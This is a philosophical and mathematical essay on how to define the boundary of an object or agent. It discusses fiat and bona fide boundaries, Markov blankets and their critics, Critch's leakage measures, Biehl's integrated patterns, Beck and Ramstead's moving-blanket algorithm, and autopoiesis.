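So far, the candidates have differed only at the edges of something that clearly stands out from its surroundings, but some boundaries don't follow any physical difference at all. In *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries*, Smith and Varzi (1997) call a boundary *bona fide* if it follows a physical gap or a difference in quality, such as a change of material. Their example is the surface of the moon. They call a boundary *fiat* if it exists because people have drawn it, as with the border of Wyoming where it ignores the terrain.

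They argue that the distinction is absolute, and that only fiat boundaries involve vagueness. The name "Mount Everest" applies equally well to many slightly different collections of molecules, but each collection is precise. The two kinds of boundary also differ when things touch. Neighbouring states share a border, whereas two people shaking hands don't share a surface.

However, Smith and Varzi concede that, to a physicist, a solid body is a set of separate particles, and its surface is a fiat boundary, like a smooth curve drawn through scattered data. Vogt, Grobe and colleagues (2012), in *Fiat or Bona Fide Boundary*, conclude that whether a boundary is fiat or bona fide depends on resolution. Strozzi (2022), in *Morphological stability and identity in self-organizing systems*, gives the example of a metal sphere. Its surface is clear at the scale of a metre but diffuse at the scale of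 electrons, where some electrons leave the sphere and others join it.

The surface of a drop is still less conventional than a state border. At a resolution of a tenth of a millimetre, the density of water changes abruptly at the surface, and anyone who measures it will find the change in the same place. There is no such change at any resolution where Wyoming's border crosses uniform ground. The distinction between the two kinds of boundary therefore holds if we state the resolution along with the boundary.

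Vogt and colleagues argue that function and shared history, as well as physical gaps, can mark a boundary independently of us. The active centre of an enzyme has no surface separating it from the rest of the molecule, but it may still be a natural unit because of what it does. An agent's boundary could likewise depend on function or shared history, in which case looking for a physical surface would be the wrong way to find it.

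### Does a blurred edge make an object less real?

Strozzi holds that there is no purely objective way to separate an object from its environment. A blurred edge gives this only limited support. It shows that no single sharp surface is the true one, but it doesn't show that the object is unreal unless real objects must have sharp edges. A drop of water gives good reason to reject that assumption. It falls, evaporates, and has a higher pressure inside than outside, wherever in the thin film we draw the dividing surface.

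Something can be real even if people chose its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that the North Sea is objective although we chose which part of the world's water to call by that name. The entry compares such objects to cookies cut from dough. The dough exists regardless of the baker, who decides only how to divide it into cookies. An agent with an entirely conventional boundary would be real only in this weaker sense.

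A blurred boundary gives us reason to doubt that there is a distinct object when the blur is as wide as the object. As water approaches its critical temperature, about 374 °C, its surface tension falls towards zero and the edge between liquid and vapour widens. At the critical point there is no difference between liquid and vapour, so there can't be a drop of water.

Every candidate for being Tibbles contains the same brain and walks to the same bowl, so anyone predicting her behaviour can use whichever is convenient. Michie's noughts-and-crosses machine is a harder case, because the candidates with and without the human operator behave differently, and measuring the edges of the matchboxes more precisely would not tell us which to choose.

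## Can a boundary be defined by what it screens off?

We can find a boundary for Michie's machine by tracing how information flows instead of measuring edges. The bead counts affect the opponent only through the machine's moves, so someone who knows every move so far can't predict the opponent any better by looking inside the boxes. The moves therefore screen off the beads from the opponent, which makes them a Markov blanket. They separate the machine's inside from its outside even though they have no surface or location. Many researchers have proposed that an agent's boundary is a blanket of this kind.

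### Blankets in a graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 in his work on reasoning with probabilities. He drew the dependencies among variables as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly, and the arrows never form a loop.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains blankets with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm example. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in the house, and movement sets off the alarm. A power surge can set it off too. When the alarm rings, two neighbours, Gloria and John, may phone the owner, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

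A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For John's phone call, the blanket is the alarm and the tinnitus. If we know both, learning that there was a burglar doesn't help us predict whether John will phone. For the movement, the blanket is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge.

The blanket also has to include the surge, because surges and movement, though unrelated, become informative about each other once we know the alarm's state. If we know that the alarm rang, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely, since something must have set the alarm off.

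### One system, with and without a leak

Whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on how finely we describe the system. Suppose a sealed box contains two coins, each equally likely to show heads or tails. A display on the lid shows both faces, and someone across the room copies the display into a notebook. Let $Z$ be the coins, $B$ the display and $S$ the notebook. Leakage is the information that the inside and the outside still share once we know the boundary:

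$$I(Z{:}S \mid B) = H(Z \mid B) - H(Z \mid B, S)$$

The display shows both coins, so someone who has seen it has nothing left to learn from the notebook. Both terms are 0, and so is the leakage.

Now suppose we describe the display in less detail, recording only what it shows for the first coin. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the second coin, which the notebook removes, so the leakage is 1 bit. The box has not changed, and everything in the notebook still got there through the display, but our description omits the part of the display that showed the second coin. If we also ignore the second coin in the box and in the notebook, the leakage returns to 0.

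| Inside ($Z$) | Boundary ($B$) | Outside ($S$) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| both coins | both coins | both coins | 0 bits |
| both coins | first coin | both coins | 1 bit |
| first coin | first coin | first coin | 0 bits |
| first coin | second coin | first coin | 1 bit |

In the last row, all three descriptions are equally coarse, but the boundary records the wrong coin. The boundary has to keep whatever detail the inside and the outside share, so the amount of detail isn't all that matters.

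Describing the inside or the outside less finely cannot increase leakage, but describing the boundary less finely can increase or decrease it. For example, suppose two people toss coins out of each other's sight, and a referee announces whether the coins match. Given the announcement, each coin's result determines the other's, so the leakage is 1 bit. If we leave the announcement out of the description, the leakage is 0. The power surge and the movement are related in the same way through the alarm.

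Low leakage is also easy to get by discarding detail. A description that records nothing about the inside has no leakage, so a leakage figure means little unless we also know how much detail the description keeps.

### From graphs to living things

In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019), the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to define a thing. He assumes that anything that exists has *internal states* that a Markov blanket separates statistically from the *external states* around it. He divides the blanket into *sensory states*, which internal states do not influence, and *active states*, which external states do not influence. The outside therefore affects the inside through the sensory states, and the inside affects the outside through the active states. In a swimming bacterium, the sensory states might be those of its chemical receptors, and the active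 states those of the motors that turn its flagella.

Friston also uses the *free energy principle* to interpret the internal states as making inferences about the outside. Free energy here is an upper limit on how surprising the sensory states are, given a model of what causes them. A system that keeps its free energy low tends to stay in the conditions it needs to survive.

Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it* illustrated the division with a simulated "primordial soup", which Bruineberg and colleagues examine step by step. Particles move through a viscous fluid and affect their neighbours through short-range mechanical and electrochemical forces. A third of the particles can't exert the electrochemical force on others. Once the particles have formed a blob, Friston draws an arrow wherever one particle affects another electrochemically. He takes the eight most densely connected particles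 as the inside and uses the arrows to find their blanket. Blanket particles are sensory if external particles affect them, and active if not. The blanket surrounds the inside much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the particles are packed closely and the forces act only over short distances. They also point out that Friston could have chosen to start with more or fewer than eight particles, count the mechanical forces too, or set a different threshold for treating two particles as connected. In an earlier draft of the paper, they add that a blanket doesn't define what is inside, because one has to choose the inside before one can find the blanket. Half a cell has a blanket, just as a whole cell does. A similar difficulty arose in the Game of Life, where every finite set of grid cells has a boundary.

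Friston finds blankets at every scale. From far away, a solar system consists of bodies with surfaces. Closer up, the Earth's surface has weather and geography, and a city on it has flows of commuters. Each commuter has a brain, and each brain has cells with surfaces. The hidden interior at one scale contains blankets at the next. Friston concludes that no scale is privileged, other than the one that "matters" for the thing in question.

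To move up a scale, he drops the internal states and combines the blanket states into fewer, slower variables. He argues that the new variables obey the same form of equation, a predictable flow plus random fluctuations. However, the two-coin box shows that merging a blanket's states can stop it from screening off the inside from the outside. A blanket at one scale therefore doesn't guarantee a blanket at the next, so one has to check again with the new variables.

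### Is the blanket in the world or in the model?

Bruineberg and colleagues accuse Friston and others of mistaking a property of a model for a property of the world. They compare blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help people read the map but don't correspond to lines on the ground. They argue that researchers writing about the free energy principle treat blankets more like the rivers and mountains. They suggest the name "Pearl blanket" for the statistical tool and "Friston blanket" for the supposed physical boundary.

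Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer makes motor neurons in the patient's spine fire, and the neurons move the leg. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire, and someone else can move the leg by kicking it. If the brain's command is the inside, its blanket contains the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer, because the hammer also makes the neurons fire. If the spinal neurons are the inside instead, the blanket contains both the hammer and the kick. We must then either accept a hammer as part of the patient's boundary or exclude it and give up defining the boundary by conditional independence.

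A more detailed model removes the hammer from the blanket of the brain's command. The hammer stretches a tendon, which sends a signal along a nerve to the spine, and if we add these steps, the nerve signal takes the hammer's place. But this supports the more general objection that where the blanket falls depends on how finely the model divides the chain of causes. Bruineberg and colleagues cite Anderson's worry that one can always find a cause still closer to the brain, down to the ions at the last gate. The blanket also depends on the data, because researchers usually choose the simplest network that accounts for their data. Brain scans that average over many neurons, for instance, can't support a model of single neurons.

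In *Making reification concrete*, one of more than thirty commentaries published with the target paper, Andrews replies that scientists often talk about the world as though it had the structure of their models, and that this is harmless as long as it doesn't mislead them about causes. On this view, Friston's followers are exploring ideas and haven't yet claimed to discover anything. This is a reasonable defence of the simulated soup, but it doesn't fit everything they have written. Ramstead and colleagues, whom the target paper quotes, state that their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "are ontological", meaning that they concern what exists.

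Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but object to drawing it sharply. A researcher can start with a blanket as a tool and then add features of the real boundary, such as the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane. These additions make the model more specific about causes and its blanket a better guide to something physical. Bruineberg and colleagues suspect that the added assumptions supply all of the explanation. Seth and colleagues answer that these assumptions are often part of the explanation, and that the blanket still helps by picking out the parts of the model that concern the boundary.

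The two-coin box suggests that the charge holds only in part. Bruineberg and colleagues are right that one can't find an agent's boundary just by doing the calculation, because the mathematics doesn't determine which variables to use. But this doesn't make blankets arbitrary, because once we have chosen the variables and their probabilities, the leakage is a matter of fact.

Allen, in *The seductive allure of cargo cult computationalism*, agrees with the charge against Friston and cites a paper written with Friston as an example of models that researchers reuse for new topics with little change. Aguilera and Buckley, in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, raise a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the variables. In a network without loops, one can find a blanket by looking at which variables are directly connected. Living systems have loops,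 both internally and with their surroundings, and they are far from equilibrium. Aguilera and Buckley report that in linear systems of this kind, limited connections usually fail to produce a blanket. A cell could interact with the world only through its membrane and still depend statistically on the world given the membrane's state. They haven't shown this for nonlinear systems, and they allow that blankets can occur in special cases.

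A delay alone can produce a similar effect. Suppose a lamp in a window turns red or green at random each minute. One clerk indoors and one outdoors each write down the colour the lamp showed a minute ago. Their notes always agree, but the lamp's present colour is independent of what they wrote. The leakage is 1 bit, even though all the clerks' information came through the lamp.

### Measuring leakage in each direction

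The clerks' leak disappears if we ask what helps to predict the next minute. The indoor clerk's next note will be the lamp's present colour, so the outdoor clerk's note doesn't help someone who can already see the lamp to predict it. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) bases a definition of a boundary on this kind of prediction. The definition is meant partly for AI safety, where one problem is confining a system to particular output channels.

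Critch divides the state of the whole world into four parts:

- the *viscera* $V$, or the inside of the system;
- the *active boundary* $A$, which the viscera mostly control;
- the *passive boundary* $P$, which the environment mostly controls;
- the *environment* $E$.

Together the four describe everything in the world without counting anything twice. They need not be regions of space. Two quantities then measure how much influence bypasses the proper channels:

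$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) : E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1}) : V_t \,\big|\, A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

*Infiltration* is what the present environment reveals about the system's next state beyond what the system's own present state reveals. *Exfiltration* is what the viscera reveal about the next state of the passive boundary and the environment beyond what everything outside the viscera reveals. $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the values from all time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. The boundary is perfect if both quantities are zero, and if both are small, it is what Critch calls an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because it has separate channels for influence going in and out.

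Averaging infiltration over the steps can give a very different result from taking the maximum. Suppose that once in 1,000 steps, radiation sets a memory cell inside the system directly to one of two equally likely values. The average infiltration is then 0.001 bits, but the maximum is 1 bit. The average is a good guide to how closed the system usually is, while the maximum can reveal a single serious breach.

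Critch's definition also works better for the knee-jerk reflex. A full description of the world includes the stretched tendon, which can belong to the passive boundary while the hammer stays in the environment. Because the measures use only the present state to predict the next one, the boundary doesn't have to include every other cause of the system's effects.

A living system's boundary and viscera must also together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. Critch uses this condition to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, a great deal crosses each boundary, but neither violates the other's boundary if each opens its membrane according to its own way of making decisions.

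Both measures require a probability distribution over histories of the world, and the choice of distribution can change the answer. For example, if a single glider crosses an empty grid in the Game of Life from a known starting position, only one history is possible, so every mutual information is zero. Half the glider together with a patch of empty grid then has as perfect a boundary as the whole glider. We could rule out accidental boundaries like this by including histories in which other patterns hit the glider, but then we have to choose which histories to include.

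One solution is to use interventions. Suppose a memory cell inside a machine copies a switch outside it, bypassing the passive boundary, but the switch is off in every history we consider. The infiltration is then zero, because the switch never varies. If we turn the switch on and the memory cell changes, we have found the connection. We still have to decide which interventions count, because a strong enough intervention can get through any boundary. A sensible restriction is to allow only interventions that resemble what the system's usual surroundings could do to it.

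### How many blankets does one person have?

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses a Markov blanket to argue that the mind has a definite edge. He thinks the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its predictions about movement. Once the states of this blanket are known, information about the rest of the body and the world doesn't help predict the mind's states. Hohwy concludes that a mind couldn't distinguish between two very different worlds that produced the same sensory input.

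Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, agrees that organisms have boundaries but denies that blankets are unique or fixed. Blankets can nest inside one another and can change over an organism's life, as when a caterpillar grows wings. Theorists emphasise different blankets depending on what they want to explain.

An extension of the two-coin box supports Clark on uniqueness. Suppose a camera relays the display to a screen in the corridor, and the person with the notebook copies the screen. The display and the screen each screen off the coins from the notebook with zero leakage, so measuring leakage can't settle whether the box ends at its lid or in the corridor. Requiring a blanket to have no redundant members, for which Pearl had a separate term, doesn't settle it either, because the display and the screen are each enough alone. Similarly, if a signal passes from the retina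 along the optic nerve to the brain, one could draw the mind's edge at either end of the nerve, so Hohwy needs some further reason to prefer the receptors.

### Why does a rock have a blanket too?

Heat from the air reaches the middle of a rock only through the layers in between. We can treat the outermost layer as the passive boundary, the layer beneath it as the active boundary, and everything further in as the viscera. If heat passes only between neighbouring layers in each time step, the next temperatures of the active boundary and the viscera don't depend directly on the air, so infiltration is zero. The next temperatures of the air and the passive boundary don't depend directly on the viscera, so exfiltration is also zero. The active boundary does nothing we would call acting, but Critch's measures don't require it to.

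The requirement that a living system make decisions is meant to exclude things like rocks, but Critch's formal version doesn't exclude them. In that version, a decision rule is any function that takes the present state of the viscera and boundary and gives probabilities for the next state of the viscera and active boundary. The law of heat flow is such a function, and it describes a rock's temperature accurately for as long as the rock stays in one piece. To exclude the rock, we would need a narrower definition of a decision.

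Requiring the system to minimise free energy is not enough either. Bruineberg and colleagues point to work showing that even a Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, meets that requirement. In his 2019 paper, Friston uses blankets to define things in general and treats autonomous things as a special case. Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues had gone further in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), where they held that we can think of any system with a blanket as "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'" (quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues).

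How a system responds to damage separates agents from rocks better than how long its boundary lasts, since many rocks outlast people. A chipped rock stays chipped, whereas a person with a cut stops the bleeding, protects the wound and grows new skin. We could therefore require that a system's own activity restore its blanket after damage. But the new skin consists of cells that weren't there before the cut, so if a blanket is a fixed list of cells, the healed person no longer has the same blanket.

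## How can a boundary be found when the system moves or swaps its parts?

A glider in Conway's Game of Life moves one cell diagonally every four steps. It always has five live cells, and after eight steps all five are different from the ones it started with. The cells stay where they are and only switch on or off, but people watching the grid see one glider travelling rather than a succession of new ones.

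Organisms replace their material too. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that living systems, unlike machines, continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries. Nave concludes that organisms do not have stable Markov blankets, whether or not such blankets are a real feature of anything else.

We can follow a glider with an ordinary blanket if we treat each cell at each time step as a separate variable. The boundary is then a list of cells at step 0, other cells at step 1, and so on. If the grid is otherwise empty and we know where the glider starts, we can write this list in advance. We can't do that when the system's path depends on what happens to it.

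### The grasshopper

In 2023, Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat against using Markov blankets as agents' boundaries. A blanket in a graph is a set of nodes that stays the same however events turn out. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, which presents Demski's view as a fictional conversation, illustrates the problem with a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on a stimulus. The nodes are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times. If we include the regions along both paths, the set also contains empty air. If we include only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be, we lose it when it jumps.

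Suppose the grasshopper jumps to a left or a right stone with equal probability. It is hungry half the time and raises its antennae only when it is hungry. A bird can see the antennae, so it knows whether the grasshopper is hungry. Take whatever is on the left stone as the boundary between the grasshopper's hunger and the bird. If the grasshopper jumped left, its antennae are on that stone and the leakage is 0. If it jumped right, the left stone is bare, and the hunger and the bird's knowledge share 1 bit that isn't in the boundary. The average leakage is 0.5 bits. Adding the right stone to the boundary reduces the leakage to 0, but one of the two stones is always empty. After ten equal jumps along a line, each to the left or right, the boundary would have to include 11 places, ten of them empty.

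Waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps doesn't help us find its boundary. Demski notes that a blanket depends on a model's probabilities before anyone learns the variables' values. Once we know every value, no uncertainty remains, so all the variables are trivially independent and any set of them is a blanket. We could instead build a model with one node for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is, and easily draw a blanket around that node. But to build that model, we would already need to have found the grasshopper.

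John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. The boundary variables can be any quantities calculated from the whole state of the world, not just nodes in the graph, as long as they screen off the inside from the outside. "The position of the antennae, wherever the grasshopper is" is one such quantity. It has no leakage in the example, and it doesn't include a bare stone. Demski accepted the point and marked his post as no longer endorsed.

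The exchange left open where such variables come from. Wentworth granted that the simplest version of the proposal lacks something about where the agent is. Demski answered that someone can know the temperature and lighting at an animal's skin without knowing where the skin is. That is true, but calculating those values from the state of the world requires a rule that finds the skin in every possible state, and neither of them supplied one.

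Demski also doubted that these variables would keep their causal meaning. For example, we could make the grasshopper's location dark by switching off a lamp or by carrying the grasshopper into the shade. The two may have different effects, so "set the brightness to dark" doesn't describe a single intervention. This matters for measures like Critch's, which are supposed to separate a system's inputs from its outputs. One suggestion in the same discussion was to allow a large-scale variable only if every intervention on it matches some intervention on the small-scale variables, with the same results. Brightness would then qualify only if the lamp and the shade had the same effect on everything else in the description.

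### Patterns in place of variables

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, had already argued for looking for agents among *patterns* rather than sets of variables. A pattern assigns values to particular cells at particular times, for example "this cell is on at step 3 and that one is off at step 4". It occurs in some histories of the world but not in others, just as a fish in an aquarium could have been somewhere else in it, or absent. A set of variables is the same in every history, and only its values differ. The grasshopper's jump to the left and its jump to the right are two patterns, and neither includes the bare stone.

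Using patterns that extend through time also avoids a difficulty with collisions. Some methods identify notable structures at each step and then match them from one step to the next. This usually works for a lone glider, but if two gliders collide and one comes out, these methods don't determine whether it is either of the original two. Biehl evaluates the whole pattern at once, which makes matching unnecessary.

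Most patterns are not things in any ordinary sense, such as half a glider together with half of some distant structure. Biehl's test is that every part of a thing should make every other part more probable. We rarely see an arm without the rest of a body, and half a soap bubble lasts only a split second. A monkey's leg makes the rest of the monkey much more probable, but does very little for the probability of a nearby tree trunk. In symbols, the integration of a pattern $x$ is

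$$\iota(x) = \min_{\pi}\; \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)}$$

where $\pi$ is a way of splitting the pattern into two or more parts $x_b$. The fraction compares the probability of the whole pattern with the probability it would have if the parts were independent. The minimum picks the split at which the pattern holds together least well. If $\iota(x)$ is above zero, the pattern is more probable than the product of its parts under every split, and Biehl counts it as an entity. An entity need not be an agent, since soap bubbles probably pass.

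Suppose a grasshopper is on a certain leaf in 1 of every 100 histories, and the two stones get grasshoppers only from that leaf. The pattern "on the leaf, then on the left stone" has a probability of 1/200. The product of its parts' probabilities is 1/100 × 1/200, which is 100 times smaller, so the integration is about 6.6 bits. The jump to the right gets the same score. The test therefore follows the grasshopper in both directions, though it doesn't connect the two patterns as things one animal could have done. Biehl defines action and perception separately.

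The result depends on the probabilities we start with. If the grasshopper is certain to be on the leaf, the pattern's probability and the product of its parts' probabilities are both 1/2, so the integration drops to zero. A lone glider with a known starting position also scores zero, as it did on Critch's measures. If each cell of the starting grid is on or off at random, the first frame of a glider scores zero by itself because its cells are independent. It could count as an entity only together with later frames.

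### What Biehl found in two cells

Biehl worked out the integrated patterns for a system of two cells. Each cell is equally likely to be white or black and keeps its color for all three time steps. The pattern "top cell white at steps 1 and 2" has a probability of 1/2, because a cell that starts white stays white. Multiplying the probabilities of its two parts gives 1/4, so the integration is 1 bit. The pattern "both cells white at step 1" has a probability of 1/4, which equals the product of its parts' probabilities, so its integration is zero and it isn't an entity.

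Each history contains eight integrated patterns, four for each cell, and all of them score exactly 1 bit. None includes both cells, which is correct because the cells are independent. But we would expect one entity per cell, not four. The four overlapping patterns are the cell's full history, the cell at steps 1 and 2, the cell at steps 2 and 3, and the cell at steps 1 and 3 with a gap between them. Because their scores are equal, the scores give no reason to prefer the longest pattern.

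A theorem of Biehl's suggests one way to choose. We score every way of dividing a complete history and keep the divisions that cannot be cut more finely without raising the score. Every piece in these divisions is either a single cell at a single time or an integrated pattern, and every integrated pattern in the history is a piece of at least one of them. The two-cell history has 203 divisions, counting the one that leaves it whole. The lowest score is zero, and the finest division with that score separates the top cell's three steps from the bottom cell's three steps, which are the two things we would expect. The extra patterns come from divisions with higher scores. We could exclude them by keeping only this finest zero-score division, but that would add a rule to the definition.

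In a second system, the pair of cells keeps its joint state with probability 0.97 at each step and otherwise jumps at random to one of the other three states. The scores for an undisturbed history barely change. For example, the single cell that stays white for two steps scores 0.97 bits instead of 1. If the cell turns from white to black, the score is about −4.6 bits, so the cell before the flip and the cell after it don't form one entity. In a history where the pair jumps at both steps, the probability of the whole history is never higher than the product of its parts' probabilities, however one divides it.

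The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. Three steps of a seven-by-seven Game of Life involve 147 variables, which have $2^{147}$ (more than $10^{44}$) possible combinations of values, and a direct calculation needs a probability for each one. The number of ways to divide a pattern grows even faster. Biehl uses the glider as a guiding example but calculates integration only for the two-cell systems.

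### Letting an algorithm label the parts

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, keep Markov blankets but let them move. They work within Friston's free energy principle but accept its critics' point that having a blanket isn't enough to make something an object. Requiring a blanket to keep the same elements forever would wrongly exclude flames and wrongly count any stretch of unburned fuse as an object.

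Their additional principle is to look for the moving blankets that give the simplest account of how the whole system behaves. This offers an answer to the question that Wentworth and Demski left open, because the rule for finding the boundary comes from compressing the data.

The algorithm starts with measurements of many small elements over time. It assumes that a few hidden large-scale variables drive them, in three groups: $s$ for the environment, $b$ for the boundary and $z$ for the inside. In the version that Beck and Ramstead tested, the values at the next step (marked with a dash) depend linearly on the present ones:

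$$\begin{pmatrix} s' \\ b' \\ z' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0 \\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ b \\ z \end{pmatrix} + \text{constant} + \text{noise}$$

The two zeros give this model a blanket because they let the environment and the inside influence each other only through the boundary.

Each element also has a label ("environment", "boundary" or "inside") that determines which group of variables drives it at that moment. Labels can change from one step to the next, but an element has to be part of the boundary before it can move from environment to inside, just as a molecule has to pass through the membrane to enter a cell. A label can cover several "roles", so elements that behave differently, such as burned and unburned fuse, can both belong to the environment.

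The algorithm knows neither the labels nor the large-scale variables at the start, so it estimates them in turn:

1. It uses its current estimate of the large-scale variables to work out how probable each label is for each element at each time.
2. It uses those labels to re-estimate the large-scale variables.
3. After repeating these two steps, it updates the rules of motion and the other parameters, and begins again.

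The procedure can give different answers from different starting points, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system. They compared the runs using a Bayesian score that rises when a model makes the data more probable and falls when the model needs extra complexity to do so.

### Four tests

The first test was a simulated Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass momentum along the row when one swings into the rest. The simulations began with zero to three balls pulled aside and small random disturbances. An older method, which uses the forces between the balls to look for a fixed blanket, found one object centred on the middle ball however the balls moved. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly stationary balls as the environment. The boundary consisted of balls that briefly reached high speed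 in a collision, so most of the time no ball belonged to it.

In its second most common answer, the stationary balls were the boundary, a ball swinging on one side was the object, and a ball swinging on the other side was the environment. Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the cradle either as a single pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. This is a fair defence of both answers, but simplicity still didn't lead every run to the same boundary, even with the data and the level of description fixed.

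For the burning fuse, the algorithm received the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points along the fuse and at 800 times, for 200 simulated flames. The best-scoring solution labelled the burning zone as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and both the fuse ahead and the burned remains behind as environment. In one example the flame went out partway through, and the object label disappeared at about the same time. This is the clearest success of the four, because no part of the fuse stays in the flame for long. Some runs gave less sensible answers, such as labelling the burned stretch as the object, but they scored lower.

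The large-scale variables for the fuse were less intuitive than the labels. The inside variable followed the heat released and had little to do with the flame's position. The environment variable tracked that position best.

The Lorenz attractor is the path of a point that moves chaotically in three dimensions, circling one of two lobes for a while and then switching to the other. Given only the point's position, the algorithm labelled the point "object" near the left lobe, "environment" near the right lobe and "boundary" on the way between them. Beck and Ramstead suggest that we could see this as one object that changes its identity. But because there is only one element, the labels separate two kinds of behaviour rather than a thing from its surroundings. This is useful, but it shows that the algorithm can identify an object and a boundary where nothing has an inside.

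The last test used Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract or repel one another depending on their distance. A random soup of particles forms something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The membrane later grows rotating structures that resemble flagella, and the nucleus tightens. The algorithm used five of the 11 objects available to it: the disordered soup, the simple membrane, the complex membrane, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels as they moved.

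The algorithm found the cell's parts without anyone pointing them out, but it gave the membrane a new label when the membrane changed form. Most people would say that the same membrane had grown flagella. The method can follow an object whose material is completely replaced, as it did with the flame, but in this test it treated a change in behaviour as a new object. This would be a serious fault when tracking an agent that learns or grows up.

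### What the user still chooses

Beck and Ramstead say that their approach removes the need for boundaries that users draw themselves. It does remove the drawing, but users still make several choices that affect where the boundary falls:

- what to measure, and how finely;
- the maximum number of objects, large-scale variables and roles;
- the form of the rules of motion, which here are linear;
- how labels change, which here doesn't depend on the large-scale variables.

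The maximum numbers of large-scale variables and roles matter less than the choice of what to measure, because the scoring discourages the algorithm from using more than it needs. The fuse model could use 12 of each, and it typically used about six variables and seven roles. But the algorithm could not have found the flame if nobody had recorded the temperature, fuel or oxidiser along the fuse.

The equations also treat the inside and the environment alike. Swapping the names $s$ and $z$ gives an equally good model, so when the model has a single object, someone still has to decide which side of the boundary is the agent.

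The assumption of linear motion also means that the model treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and without new data its labels drift towards being equally probable. Beck and Ramstead therefore warn that this version can't be relied on for prediction. This is a problem by their own standard, because they hold that labels have no special metaphysical status and are good when they help us predict and compress what we observe. So far, the tests mainly show that the labels often match intuitions people already had about the systems tested.

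### Does the boundary settle what kind of thing it is?

Beck and Ramstead also use boundaries to classify objects. They write $p(b_\tau)$ for the probabilities of all the ways a boundary can behave over time, and hold that two objects with the same $p(b_\tau)$ are the same type, whatever is inside them. If what is inside an object can affect the environment only through its boundary, then two objects whose boundaries behave in exactly the same way must affect the environment in the same way. Michie's matchboxes and his later computer simulation would be the same type if they chose moves with the same probabilities against the same opponents.

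They distinguish this from a weaker kind of equivalence that compares only how often the boundary is in each state. Suppose one lamp alternates between red and green every minute, and another picks one of the two colours at random each minute. Both are red half the time, so they are weakly equivalent, but they aren't strongly equivalent because only the second lamp can show red twice in a row.

The argument for ignoring the inside is sound if the boundary has no leakage. If an object also affects its surroundings by a route that the boundary variables leave out, two objects can have the same $p(b_\tau)$ but different effects. For most real objects, we also can't measure $p(b_\tau)$ directly. A person's boundary, for example, takes only one course through life, so we have to get the probabilities from a model instead of counting how often each course occurs.

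The types also depend on the environment, as Beck and Ramstead acknowledge. A thermostat's boundary includes the temperature it senses and the switch it controls, so $p(b_\tau)$ describes the behavior of both the room and the thermostat. The same thermostat switches on more often in a cold house than in a warm one, so by this definition it has a different type in each. A thermostat that switches on below 18 degrees and one that switches on below 20 have the same type in a room that never falls below 25, since both stay off.

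We could try to remove this dependence by comparing only the objects' policies, meaning the probability of each action given what the object has sensed so far. Beck and Ramstead show that the policy follows from $p(b_\tau)$, but only for experiences that can occur in that environment. We can't learn from the warm room what either thermostat would do at 19 degrees. To find out, we would have to cool the room, and then decide which other conditions are worth testing.

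Even a definition that covered every environment would specify only a type, not an individual. Two thermostats of the same make in identical rooms have the same $p(b_\tau)$, although they are separate objects. If someone swapped them overnight, the boundary statistics in each room would not change.

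## Can a self be defined without reference to what it is made of?

We can tell apart two thermostats with the same boundary statistics by listing their parts, but this doesn't work for organisms, because they replace their parts.

People who ask what makes something alive face a similar choice. According to Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself*, most scientific answers list either ingredients or typical characteristics, such as growth and self-replication. In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela instead defined a living thing as a process that keeps producing itself. They called this *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production.

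### A network that makes its own parts

Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. These components must do two things:

- they interact in ways that keep regenerating the network that produced them;
- they make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

A bacterium meets both conditions. Its chemical reactions produce its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules together so that the reactions can continue. A car doesn't qualify, because a factory makes its parts. A crystal doesn't either, because it is defined by the arrangement of its parts, not by a process that produces them.

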